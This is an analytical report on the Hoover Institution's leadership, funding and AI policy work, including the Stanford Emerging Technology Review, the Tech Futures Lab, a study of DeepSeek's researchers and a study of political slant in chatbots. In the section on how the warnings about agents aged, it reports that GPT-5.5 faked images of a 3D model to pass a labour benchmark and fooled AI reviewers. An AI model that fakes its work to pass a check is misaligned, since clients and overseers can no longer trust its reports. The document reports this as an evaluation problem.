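# The Hoover Institution: its directors and its work on technology and AI policy

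## The institution, its three directors since 1989 and its technology programs

The Hoover Institution is a public policy research centre at Stanford University in California. Herbert Hoover, an engineer and Stanford graduate who later became US president, founded it in 1919 as an archive of documents from the First World War. It grew into a think tank in the mid-20th century. Its mission still comes from Hoover's 1959 statement to Stanford's trustees, quoted in Stanford Magazine's *A Hoover Handbook* (2021). Hoover said the institution supports the US Constitution, representative government and an economic system "based on private enterprise".

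Hoover's scholars and former officials hold the title of fellow. Most study economics, history, education or national security, and in the past few years many have also written about AI. Fellows publish under their own names and do not speak for the institution, so Hoover itself has no position on AI.

### Who runs it and who pays

Hoover belongs to Stanford but has its own board. According to the Hoover Institution's *Overseers* page, the board is responsible for strategy, financial health and preserving Hoover's "institutional independence within the framework of Stanford University". It had 122 members in 2020, many of them donors. Stanford's president and the chair of Stanford's trustees are automatically members. The director, however, answers to Stanford's president, as Condoleezza Rice, the current director, explained to the university's Faculty Senate in January 2021 (Stanford University,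 *Stanford’s relationship to the Hoover Institution highlights Faculty Senate discussion*).

For the most recent appointment, a ten-member search committee chaired by the Hoover economist John Taylor looked for candidates, and Stanford's president announced the result, according to Stanford University's *Condoleezza Rice to lead Stanford's Hoover Institution* (2020). The director runs the staff and the budget, raises money, recruits fellows and starts programs, but has much less control over what fellows write. Rice told the senate that senior fellows form the core of Hoover's governance, that new ones go through a four-step appointment process, and that 66 percent of them had tenure in Stanford departments. The ranks below them are research fellows on fixed terms, postdoctoral scholars and visiting fellows, who have often just left government.

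The Hoover Institution's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) gives the latest accounts, for the year to August 31, 2025. Operating revenue was $111.4 million, about nine-tenths of it from gifts for current spending ($54 million) and the endowment payout ($47.4 million). Operating spending was $130 million, and Hoover covered the gap with money from earlier years, including $18.3 million from unrestricted reserves. The endowment was $921 million, up from $832 million a year earlier.

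Stanford contributes a small share of Hoover's funding, though more than is usually described. Rice put it at less than 2 percent of the operating budget in 2021. In the 2025 accounts it was $5 million, or nearly 4 percent of spending. The 2025 figure includes support for the library and archives, which Rice's may have left out.

### The three directors

John Raisian, a labour economist, was director from 1989 to 2015. He succeeded W. Glenn Campbell, who had held the post for almost thirty years. Hoover's security work under Raisian followed the concerns of the time and hardly involved AI. George Shultz, who had been Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, and the physicist Sidney Drell made Hoover a base for their campaign against nuclear weapons. A task force on national security and law examined the legal questions that followed the attacks of September 2001, such as detention and surveillance.

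Thomas Gilligan, director from September 2015 to September 2020, was also an economist. He learned Russian in the US Air Force and intercepted Soviet communications from reconnaissance aircraft. He later worked for Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers and came to Hoover after seven years as dean of the business school at the University of Texas at Austin. While he was director, technology became a separate subject of study at Hoover. A working group on national security, technology and law, led by the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, published papers on cybersecurity and surveillance. In 2018 Shultz, then 97, began a project called Governance in an Emerging New World, on how governments could cope with new technology, ageing populations and migration at the same time. The project included AI, but little of Hoover's work in these years was mainly about it. The Hoover Institution now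 uses the working group's old web address for its Technology Policy Accelerator, which seems to have replaced the group.

Rice became director on September 1, 2020. She trained as a specialist on the Soviet Union, joined Stanford in 1981, became a Hoover senior fellow in 1991 and was the university's provost from 1993 to 1999. She then served George W. Bush as national security adviser and, from 2005 to 2009, as secretary of state. Nearly everything Hoover now does on AI began under her. She is also on the advisory council of the university's main AI centre, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), according to Stanford HAI's *Condoleezza Rice* page.

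The 2020 announcement did not specify the length of her term. She was still director in autumn 2026, when she appeared with Demis Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist, at a gathering for supporters, according to the Hoover Institution's *Inside Hoover’s 2026 Fall Retreat*. Neither Stanford nor Hoover appears to have announced a renewal or a successor.

### The Technology Policy Accelerator

Most of Hoover's work on emerging technology takes place in the Technology Policy Accelerator, which the 2025 annual report presents as new. Hoover says the program's purpose is to help leaders in government and business understand new technology and its geopolitical effects, so that they can "advance American interests and values". This national aim shapes which questions the program takes up.

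Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies American intelligence agencies, directs the Accelerator. She worked in the Clinton administration and chairs a Stanford committee on AI and international security. In the annual report, she describes the Accelerator as a place for action as much as analysis, with quarterly gatherings, podcasts and questions such as "Where is the herd likely to be wrong?"

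Its best-known product is the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a report on ten technologies for policymakers. Three other initiatives deal with defense technology, biotechnology and space. Tech Track II is an annual meeting of officials, executives and academics. The name comes from diplomacy, where "track two" talks are unofficial, so people can try out ideas without committing their governments. Hoover has published little about what happens at the meetings, so their influence is hard to judge from outside. A newer initiative is called Nerds of the Roundtable.

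The status of the Tech Futures Lab, which runs exercises on how technology could catch governments unprepared, is less certain. The Hoover Institution listed it among the Accelerator's initiatives in June 2026, alongside a robotics project marked "coming soon". Both were gone from the list by November, though that may only reflect a website cleanup.

Judging by their names, none of the initiatives on the current list is solely about AI. The annual report also announced that the Accelerator would recruit Hoover's first fellow devoted to studying AI. Hoover already had science fellows with expertise in AI, whom the Review brings together with Stanford engineers. But at the end of 2025, most of the people writing about AI policy under Hoover's name had come from political science, law, history or economics.

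### AI work elsewhere at Hoover

Several fellows run AI projects outside the Accelerator. Andrew Hall, a political economist with a joint post at Stanford's business school, founded and directs the Free Systems lab. The lab studies how people can keep their liberty and a say in how AI is governed as algorithms spread. It also tests frontier AI models, runs governance pilots and builds prototype tools. Hall also leads a Hoover team that, according to the institution's *Human Empowerment in the Age of AI*, is to draw up a research agenda for keeping humans in control of AI.

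Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies military technology and has written a history of American unmanned weapons, leads the Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative. In its games, players act as governments or commanders during a crisis. The historian Philip Zelikow runs a separate series of workshops on urgent security choices. He also wrote a report on frontier AI, which the Hoover Institution announced on December 2, 2026, in *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*.

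The Program on Free Expression approaches AI through law. On July 21, 2026, Hoover and the US State Department held a meeting at Stanford for forty-seven foreign technology policymakers and diplomats, along with State Department officials and policy leaders from large AI companies. Sarah Shirazyan, a research fellow with the program, opened the meeting and moderated the second panel. Eugene Volokh, a law professor and senior fellow, told participants that every country now had to work out how to regulate AI "without stifling innovation".

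The first panel was about rules and growth. Speakers said a country needs computing power, good data and wide adoption to benefit from AI. They warned that a regulation that takes two years to write would be outdated by the time it took effect, and that mandatory audits and risk assessments burden small companies more than large ones. One speaker counted roughly 800 AI bills introduced in the United States in a single year, about 113 of them concerning young people. Another counted 300 new laws in one year requiring companies to keep data inside a country's borders.

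The second panel dealt with fraud, scams and dangers to children. Speakers described how AI companies layer safeguards, from training to monitoring after release, so that harm gets through only if all of them fail. They also pointed to Lantern, a program for sharing signals of child sexual exploitation between companies across platforms. One speaker credited it with more than two million shared signals and over 350,000 enforcement actions in three years.

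All this comes from the Hoover Institution's own account, which does not name most of the speakers. Most of the warnings it records are against broad rules, and the companies that such rules would bind attended. The participants did not agree on a formula for child safety. The account is a useful record of what industry and Hoover's lawyers wanted foreign officials to hear. Its figures are speakers' remarks, which Hoover did not present as research.

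### The faculty dispute

In September 2020 more than 100 Stanford faculty members signed a letter about Hoover, asking whether an institution with a "predetermined point of view" fitted a university committed to open inquiry. The pandemic had prompted the letter. Scott Atlas, a Hoover senior fellow and former head of neuroradiology at Stanford's medical centre, was advising President Trump on COVID-19 and had disputed the value of masks. That November the Faculty Senate condemned six of his actions, with 85 percent of its members in favour, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate condemns COVID-19 actions of Hoover’s Scott Atlas*.

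Rice answered the wider charge in January 2021. She said that Hoover "has a view", but that its values of personal freedom, private enterprise and representative government belong to neither party and do not determine what fellows find. She compared these values to the commitment to gender equity at another Stanford institute. She also said that fellows donate about equally to Republicans and Democrats, and named colleagues who had served Democratic presidents. John Etchemendy, a former provost, supported her, saying that about nine in ten Stanford professors are Democrats and that Hoover adds a little variety. The Stanford Daily's *Condoleezza Rice, Faculty Senate talk structure of Hoover, relationship with Stanford* (2021) reports both arguments.

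The donation figures are evidence about party loyalty, but the critics objected mostly to what some fellows published. Two weeks later four professors presented examples on COVID-19, climate change and gender, and asked for a committee to study Hoover's relationship with the university. One of them, David Palumbo-Liu, said partisanship had led some fellows "out of the realm of fact, science and good faith argumentation". The professors weakened their case by mixing claims they thought false with opinions they thought contrary to the university's values. The provost, Persis Drell, focused on this weakness and said that academic freedom forbids the university to pass institutional judgment on such speech.

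The senate declined to create the committee. Instead, three-quarters of senators backed a resolution asking Drell and Rice to report on closer cooperation, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate seeks future report on increased collaboration* (2021). The Stanford Daily reported that some faculty suspected administrators were also cautious because they feared offending donors.

The senate refused to rescind its censure of Atlas in November 2024. In October 2025, it decided that it had no power to condemn individuals (Stanford University, 2025).

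In January 2021, Stephen Monismith, an engineering professor, complained that Hoover's website put partisan commentary ahead of its scholarship. Rice agreed that Hoover should show more of the research. Commentary and research still appear side by side under Hoover's name, so anyone reading its work on AI has to check which kind they are reading.

### Ties to technology companies

Hoover's accounts report gifts only as totals, so they don't show how much comes from technology companies or their investors. The annual report lists the overseers' names and home towns but not their employers. The overseers include Thomas Siebel, who founded the software company C3 AI and for whom Volokh's chair at Hoover is named; Douglas Leone, who made his career at the venture capital firm Sequoia; and Venky Ganesan, a partner at Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. Rice was a director of C3 AI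 when it went public in December 2020, three months after she took over at Hoover. She is also a founding partner of the strategic consulting firm Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, according to her Hoover biography.

Hall's ties are the best documented, because his Hoover Institution biography lists them. He advises the company Forum AI and the research team of a16z crypto, a venture capital business, and he spent eight years advising Meta. Anthropic trained and evaluated its Opus 4.8 model using his test of whether AI models resist authoritarian requests. Some of the people at Hoover who assess AI companies, or argue about how to regulate them, have therefore worked for such companies or their investors, though none of this shows that a company has shaped a finding.

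Hoover does not appear to publish its own rule requiring fellows to disclose outside income in their papers. Stanford has a policy on conflicts of interest and commitment, but it is unclear how far it applies to fellows who hold no faculty post. The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate tables changes on conflict of interest and commitment policy* describes a meeting at which senators put off amending that policy.

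## Pooled expert judgment: the Stanford Emerging Technology Review and the Tech Futures Lab

Most Hoover publications are written by one or two fellows, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review draws on more than a hundred scholars from forty Stanford departments and institutes. The newer Tech Futures Lab also brings in outsiders. Both projects rely mainly on the opinions of well-placed people rather than on experiments or data collection, so it matters how the organisers combine those opinions and how accurate they prove to be.

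### How Stanford makes the Review

The project began when Rice invited professors from across the campus to a series of lunches and then to a dinner at her house, according to Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more*. Her model was the early nuclear era, when policy experts and scientists worked together on the dangers. She co-chairs the Review with Zegart and Jennifer Widom, the dean of Stanford's School of Engineering. Herbert Lin, a Hoover fellow who specialises in cyber policy, is its director and editor in chief.

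The co-chairs explain the method in the foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). Tenured professors lead the work on each field and give seminars to the other contributors, to discussants and to an advisory board. More than a dozen postdoctoral scholars and undergraduates interview faculty and draft background material. Each chapter covers the basics of a field, recent advances, what may come next and the policy issues. Two closing chapters cover themes common to the fields and effects on areas such as economic growth and national security.

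The seminars let knowledgeable people challenge each chapter. But the co-chairs mention no vote, no probability estimates and no procedure for recording dissent. They say only that contributors "may not agree with everything in it", so a reader can't tell whether a particular judgment has broad support or comes from one professor. The contributors also share an employer with close ties to Silicon Valley. The co-chairs present this as an advantage and list Alphabet and Nvidia among the companies that Stanford people founded, but it could equally give the contributors the same blind spots.

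The Stanford Emerging Technology Review has had three editions, in 2023, 2025 and 2026. According to its website, the team held back the second edition until a new administration was in office at the start of 2025. The 2026 edition covers AI, biotechnology, cryptography and computer security, energy, materials science, neuroscience, quantum technologies, robotics, semiconductors and space. Eight of these ten fields have been in every edition. The 2026 edition is the first with a separate chapter on quantum technologies, and it no longer has one on lasers. The team chose fields in which Stanford is strong and which the White House and other parts of government consider critical.

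The report is also teaching material. In the year before the 2026 edition, contributors briefed officials in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies, and ran multi-day boot camps for congressional staff. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Republican, spoke at the launch in the US Capitol on January 28, 2026. According to the Hoover Institution, Widom said at the launch that about a third of officials' questions had concerned AI two years earlier, and that the share now seemed to be 95 percent.

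### The 2026 chapter on AI

Officials with those questions would turn first to the AI chapter in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Much of it is a primer on how models work and fail. Its most testable passage is about agents, which are AI systems that, with little human supervision, carry out tasks such as handling invoices or managing someone's diary.

The contributors thought agents had "major limitations", starting with memory. Context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once, had risen a great deal, but they considered it still too low for many tasks with several steps, especially tasks spread over separate sessions. They also described agents as unreliable. An agent could drift from its original goal to a less relevant one, get stuck in a loop, or use up its computing resources on retries. Most agents also could not work smoothly with other agents or outside software,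 although the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024, was beginning to help.

The chapter's contributors write that freely available models and cheaper training methods may weaken the effect of restricting chip sales, but they reach no verdict on export controls. The government can try to hold rivals back, speed up innovation and adoption of American products, or attempt both. The Review's executive summary includes a firmer judgment from the semiconductor chapter, that the controls constrain China in the short term but will probably push it to build a separate technology base that is harder for the West to pressure.

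The contributors write that while American companies work on more advanced AI, China is spreading existing AI through its schools, factories and government to gain a lasting advantage from wide use. This may well be right, but the passage contains no adoption figures and no footnote.

The chapter's contributors support their claim about talent with survey data. In 2022, about 71 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, 20 percent into academia and less than 1 percent into government. The contributors blame pay, slow grants and the cost of computing. They report that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 specialised chips running for 100 days, which no university could afford. They conclude that the country is "eating its seed corn". The survey does not measure how much research was lost because graduates went into industry, and it ends before the AI boom that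 followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

### How the warnings about agents aged

The chapter gives September 2025 as its time of writing, although Stanford made some updates to the volume until December. Its examples of leading models include Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both several generations old by late 2026.

Its account of agents was fair at the time. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

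By July 2026 the best score was 16.1 percent, from Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Progress is even faster on software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

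The warning about memory is therefore out of date, at least for single jobs. A system that can finish more than a day's skilled work must keep track of many steps. It is less clear whether agents now remember well from one session to the next, because these tests consist of self-contained tasks.

Drift and loops are harder to assess because a score records failure but not its cause. Still, an agent that often drifted or got stuck could not produce such results. Some of the improvement came from software around the models. In the July test, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This directly counters drift, and the spending cap limits runaway retries. However, the unequal caps make the scores less comparable, because Fable 5 could spend $150 on a project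 and the other models $50.

The exact time horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, which is still far above one hour.

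The broader warning, that agents are unreliable in real work, has held up better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with findings from internal work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, but it shows how much harder ordinary work can be than a benchmark.

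Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and research planning. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65 percent on Epoch's scoring scheme. A month later, Hong tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's index, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

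The models METR tested were also weak at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The chapter's best warning, which the contributors make in passing, is that models can do well in exams without mastering the underlying skills, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to measure what models can do. A year later this was a bigger problem than memory. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human reviewers with AI for the Remote Labor Index, the AI reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model itself could have noticed. The chapter's list of agent failures includes drift and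 loops, but not faked work.

The annual schedule is part of the problem. If horizons double every three and a half to four months, a description of what agents can do is off by a factor of eight to ten after a year. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises the project and chairs Alphabet, warned in 2023 that an annual report would not be enough for policymakers to keep up. In response, the team planned podcasts, events and further reports. A congressional aide who read the 2026 edition that autumn would have learned a lot about the ways agents fail but very little about their failure rates.

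### Informing and advocating

The co-chairs say the Review deliberately makes no policy recommendations because Washington already has plenty that nobody remembers. They describe its mission as "informing, not advocating", and this is mostly true of the AI chapter. The passage on export controls leaves the choice to the reader, and the one on state AI laws includes both the case for local experiments and the complaint that they fragment the market.

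In the foreword, however, Rice, Widom and Zegart take policy positions, though without endorsing a specific bill. They argue that democracies, led by the United States, must stay ahead of autocracies in technology, and that only the federal government can pay for large, risky basic research but is failing to do so. Universities like Stanford would receive much of that money. Some of the chapter takeaways also come close to recommendations. The one on biotechnology includes a warning about what will happen "absent swift and ambitious actions".

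Rice has done the same in person. At the January launch she said the Review was not about recommendations, then gave a reason why leadership in these technologies "needs to be with the United States of America". A year earlier she had told State Department staff, "We have to win this race", according to the Hoover Institution. This advocacy is open, and the foreword also calls for scientific cooperation with China to reduce shared dangers. But the hundred scholars named elsewhere in the volume are experts in the technologies, so their names add no evidence for the claim that America should lead, which comes from the three co-chairs.

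The co-chairs also make a stronger claim in the foreword than their evidence supports. They write that federal spending on research and development "has plummeted", from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. Their source is a 2019 report from the Council on Foreign Relations. The 2016 figure was almost ten years old at publication, so it can't show what has happened since, including after the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which the co-chairs discuss in the next paragraph. Starting in 1964 also makes the fall look steeper, because spending on the Apollo program was then at its height. And the figures cover all federal research and development, including weapons, while the co-chairs' argument is about basic science.

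Newer data were available. A chart in the same foreword uses OECD figures up to 2024 for basic research funding from all sources. It forecasts that China will overtake the United States by the end of the decade, but only by extending the trend since 2012.

Another claim has the wrong source or the wrong year. The co-chairs write that Chinese contributions to the Nature Index, which tracks papers in 82 leading science journals, passed American ones "in 2024, for the first time". But they cite a *Nature* article from May 19, 2023, titled "China Overtakes United States on Contribution to Research in Nature Index". A 2023 article cannot support a claim about 2024, and its title suggests that China passed the United States earlier. The co-chairs may have had a later or broader version of the index in mind, but they don't cite one.

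The AI chapter has a similar slip. It credits the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index with a figure for private investment in 2024, but the note cites the 2024 edition, which was published in May 2024, too early to include a figure for the full year.

These mistakes suggest that the seminars are better at catching errors in the science than in the supporting statistics. They do not overturn the case for basic research, and China's rise in science is real.

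### The Tech Futures Lab

The Review sums up what experts know about a technology now, while the Tech Futures Lab is meant to find out what they and the government might be missing. According to the Hoover Institution, the Hewlett Foundation gave it $2.5 million in February 2026 to launch the lab and support the Tech Track II meetings. Zegart and Lin lead the lab. Maria Langan Riekhof, a visiting fellow with more than thirty years in US intelligence, plays a large part in developing it. She once ran the CIA's Red Cell, a unit set up after the September 11 attacks to challenge the agency's assumptions.

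The lab's first paper, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* by Langan Riekhof and Lin, came out in May 2026. It defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, alters a strategic field and so requires a major response. The surprise can lie in an invention's timing or use. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 came at least five years before US intelligence expected it. Small consumer drones were familiar as toys and cameras before soldiers in Ukraine used them to drop grenades. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that unplanned uses and slow side effects may now be a greater risk than failing to predict an invention.

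They admit that the definition is "somewhat discretionary". If a surprise is strategic only when it requires a major response, then policymakers partly decide what counts. Nobody can determine in advance whether a surprise is strategic, and a government that ignored an important breakthrough could keep it out of the category.

They borrow most of their advice from intelligence work. They recommend reviewing past failures to learn why analysts gave no warning or why policymakers ignored one. They also recommend watching patents and scientific papers, appointing an official devil's advocate, and "red teaming", in which scientists put themselves in a rival's place and work out what they would build under its constraints.

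Stanford University's *New Stanford lab asks, what could catch us off guard?* describes a retreat on June 23 and 24, 2026, where the lab tried out some of its methods. Rice, Hennessy and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, opened it. Participants then wrote "what if" questions about possible futures, such as what would happen if armed groups had large numbers of unmanned weapons, or if Google, Meta and Tesla were more powerful than the US government. Some questions were hopeful, such as what would follow if AI reduced political polarisation. The group also listed assumptions that might be limiting its view. One participant questioned the idea of an AI "race" with China, arguing that such a race has no finish line and that the idea draws attention away from other countries.

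### DeepSeek as the model case

The lab's favourite example is DeepSeek. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company released R1, an AI model that anyone could download and run. It performed well against leading American models, apparently at a fraction of the cost, though the cost figures are disputed. A week later, US stocks lost about $1 trillion, including $589 billion for Nvidia, according to R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 1*. Some market watchers blamed R1 for the fall.

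Langan Riekhof and Lin say that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had seen China's progress in papers, patents and commercial activity. They blame a lack of contact between officials and researchers. They also see a failure of imagination, because American observers had assumed that better hardware was always the answer. Export controls had cut Chinese engineers off from the best chips, so they tailored their software to get more out of the chips they had.

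The explanation is plausible, and its second half is useful because a red team working under China's constraints might have thought of the same solution. But the evidence that experts saw R1 coming is thin. The paper cites a discussion among Stanford faculty from February 2025 and an article from March 2025, both after the release, and people often remember having expected something once it has happened. A forecast dated 2024 would be much stronger evidence.

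It is also doubtful whether R1 meets the lab's own definition. In an article for Fox News, Rice and Zegart called it "a near-miss" that was unlikely to give China a lasting advantage. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that Sputnik led Washington to create the agency that became DARPA, but they name no comparable response to DeepSeek. R1 certainly unsettled investors and challenged a common belief about Chinese AI, but it is still debatable whether it altered a strategic field. A Hoover study of DeepSeek's researchers, covered in the next section, challenges another common belief about Chinese AI.

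### What the exercises can establish

A "what if" session can show people what they have been taking for granted. It can also introduce officials to engineers, a connection the lab says was missing before DeepSeek. Rehearsing a crisis may reveal that nobody knows whom to call. These are good reasons to hold such sessions even if the participants' predictions are wrong.

The sessions cannot show how likely any of the imagined futures is. The retreat's published examples have no probabilities or dates. A long enough list will contain something that resembles the next shock, and the lab could then cite it as foresight. Not all the ideas were surprising. One was that deepfakes, realistic fake videos and audio, could fuel huge state-backed disinformation campaigns, a danger that Langan Riekhof and Lin themselves describe as well recognised.

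To test its foresight, the lab would have to publish specific predictions with deadlines and count false alarms as well as hits. Zegart has promised something close to this. When Hoover announced the grant, she complained that "evidence-free conjecture" drives too much of the debate about technology risk, and said the lab would develop indicators of the risks it identifies. If the lab publishes those indicators, outsiders could check its work.

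In June 2026 the lab also planned to gather technology executives later that year for crisis exercises like those government officials have long used. By early December neither Stanford nor Hoover appeared to have published an account of one.

There is little evidence that either project has changed a policy decision. When the Hoover Institution announced the 2026 Review, it listed briefings, boot camps and roundtables, but no law, budget or agency decision that resulted from them. The senators' presence at the launch shows access and interest. On basic research, where the co-chairs argue hardest, policy has been moving the other way. By their own account, Washington scrapped the increases promised in 2022, and the budget proposals at the time of publication would have cut the National Science Foundation further. A boot camp may affect a bill years later without anyone recording it. Hoover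 could ask staff what they did differently afterwards, or track where hearings and bills cite the Review, but it does not appear to have published either kind of evidence.

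## Data and experiments: DeepSeek's researchers, political slant in chatbots and simulated crises

Some Hoover fellows have gathered evidence that outsiders can check. Amy Zegart has traced the careers of the people behind DeepSeek's models, Andrew Hall has tested chatbots for political slant, and Jacquelyn Schneider has compared AI models with human experts in a simulated crisis.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

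After R1 surprised Washington in January 2025, press reports often credited the model to young, untested engineers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) checked who the engineers were. Emerson Johnston was then a master's student at Stanford. The pair took the 223 names on the five research papers DeepSeek had released since January 2024 and looked them up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work that lists authors' publications, citations and institutions. They found profiles for 211 people and at least one institution for 201. They then put the institutions in date order to trace each person's moves between countries.

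Of the 201 researchers, 111 (55 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and all but four had been at a Chinese institution at some point. Forty-nine had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for a single year. In 2025, 171 were at Chinese institutions and 15 at American ones.

Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek relied on beginners. The core team of 31 researchers who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people listed on OpenAI's report on its o1 model. But the OpenAI figure covers everyone listed, and the median for DeepSeek's whole pool of researchers was lower, at 249.

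The pool included people who weren't researchers. On the paper for DeepSeek's V3 model, 47 of the 197 authors worked only in data annotation or in business and compliance. The foreword to Stanford University's 2026 Review nevertheless describes the people in the study as "China's leading AI researchers". That description fits the core team better, since nearly all its members worked in research and engineering. The core team was also slightly less homegrown, as half of the 28 members with known affiliations had spent part of their careers outside China.

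OpenAlex also records careers imperfectly. It may miss a degree taken abroad by someone who published nothing there, which makes the workforce look more Chinese-trained than it was. It can also make the workforce look less Chinese-trained by merging people who share a name, and the results contain several signs of this. The American affiliations include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital, a Houston cancer centre and Creative Commons, which are unlikely employers for DeepSeek's engineers. Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, is recorded as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although by most accounts he studied and built his businesses in China. Minghua Zhang, who is listed with more than a decade at Stony Brook University, shares a name with a climate scientist there.

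Merged records would distort the citation figures too. Zegart and Johnston found that the 49 people with American ties were among the most accomplished in the pool. But a record that combines two or three people will tend to show more institutions and more citations, so errors in the catalogue could explain part of that pattern.

These errors probably don't change the main result, which is that DeepSeek used a staff drawn overwhelmingly from Chinese institutions to train a model that rivalled the best American ones. A great many names would have to be mismatched to change that.

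### From one company to American policy

The policy conclusions are much weaker. Zegart and Johnston write that researchers who train in the United States are "not retained". Their sample can't show this, because everyone in it worked on a Chinese company's models. A Chinese graduate who stayed in the United States to build models for an American company would rarely appear on a DeepSeek paper. To measure retention, they would have to start with everyone who came to study AI at American universities and count how many were still in the country five or ten years later.

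They also conclude that America's talent advantage "is eroding", but data on one company's staff in one year cannot establish a trend, and the study includes no second Chinese lab for comparison. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* recommends better science and mathematics education and more effort to attract foreign researchers. Both may be good ideas, but the study contains no data on American schools or on why anyone left.

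Johnston and Zegart repeated the analysis in June 2026, adding the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models and using a stricter rule for inclusion. According to the Hoover Institution, the pool had grown to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had only been at Chinese institutions. Johnston and Zegart write that the earlier findings hold and that most "have sharpened".

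The central figure holds, but the share with American ties rose from 24 to about 30 percent, and the number of core-team members with purely Chinese careers fell from 14 to 10, although the team still had 31 members. Median citations in the whole pool rose from 249 to 681, partly because other scientists cited DeepSeek's own 2025 work, so some of the increase reflects the company's success rather than the quality of its hires. The update also reports that time spent in the United States did not predict who stayed, but only 13 people had been there for five years or more, too few to rule out a modest effect.

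### How Americans judge chatbots' politics

There is no agreed record of what a neutral answer looks like for Hall to use in his research on political slant. Earlier researchers gave AI models political quizzes. Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and the Stanford political scientist Justin Grimmer instead asked Americans what they thought of the models' answers.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects including the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Respondents compared anonymous answers in pairs and judged which way they leaned. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

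On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises them as unbiased, had the second strongest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In the next run, in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok was rated the most left-leaning, and only Google's Gemini did not have a noticeable left-leaning score, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*.

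The team also tried to reduce the slant by telling the models to be neutral. The answers then used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and respondents found them less slanted and better. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. This part of the study is a real experiment, and it gives companies an easy way to change how people see their products. But people may simply like hedging, and the study doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

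Hall accepts that perceived slant and bias differ. The researchers mostly chose questions about values, which facts alone cannot settle, but many political questions are partly factual, and a true answer to one of these can look partisan. As an example of balance gone wrong, he cites a February 2024 case in which Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had done society more harm. The ratings also reflect how Americans saw the answers in 2025, and respondents in another country could rate the same answers differently.

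AI companies mostly measure bias by having models grade other models' answers, which is quick and repeatable and lets them test a wider range of prompts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* includes everyday cultural questions that seem apolitical but can bring out a subtle slant. The main weakness of this method is its graders. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, two AI graders seemed to weigh the same instructions differently. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and recognised 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content. Hall's team found that AI graders often disagreed with the public about which answers were slanted.

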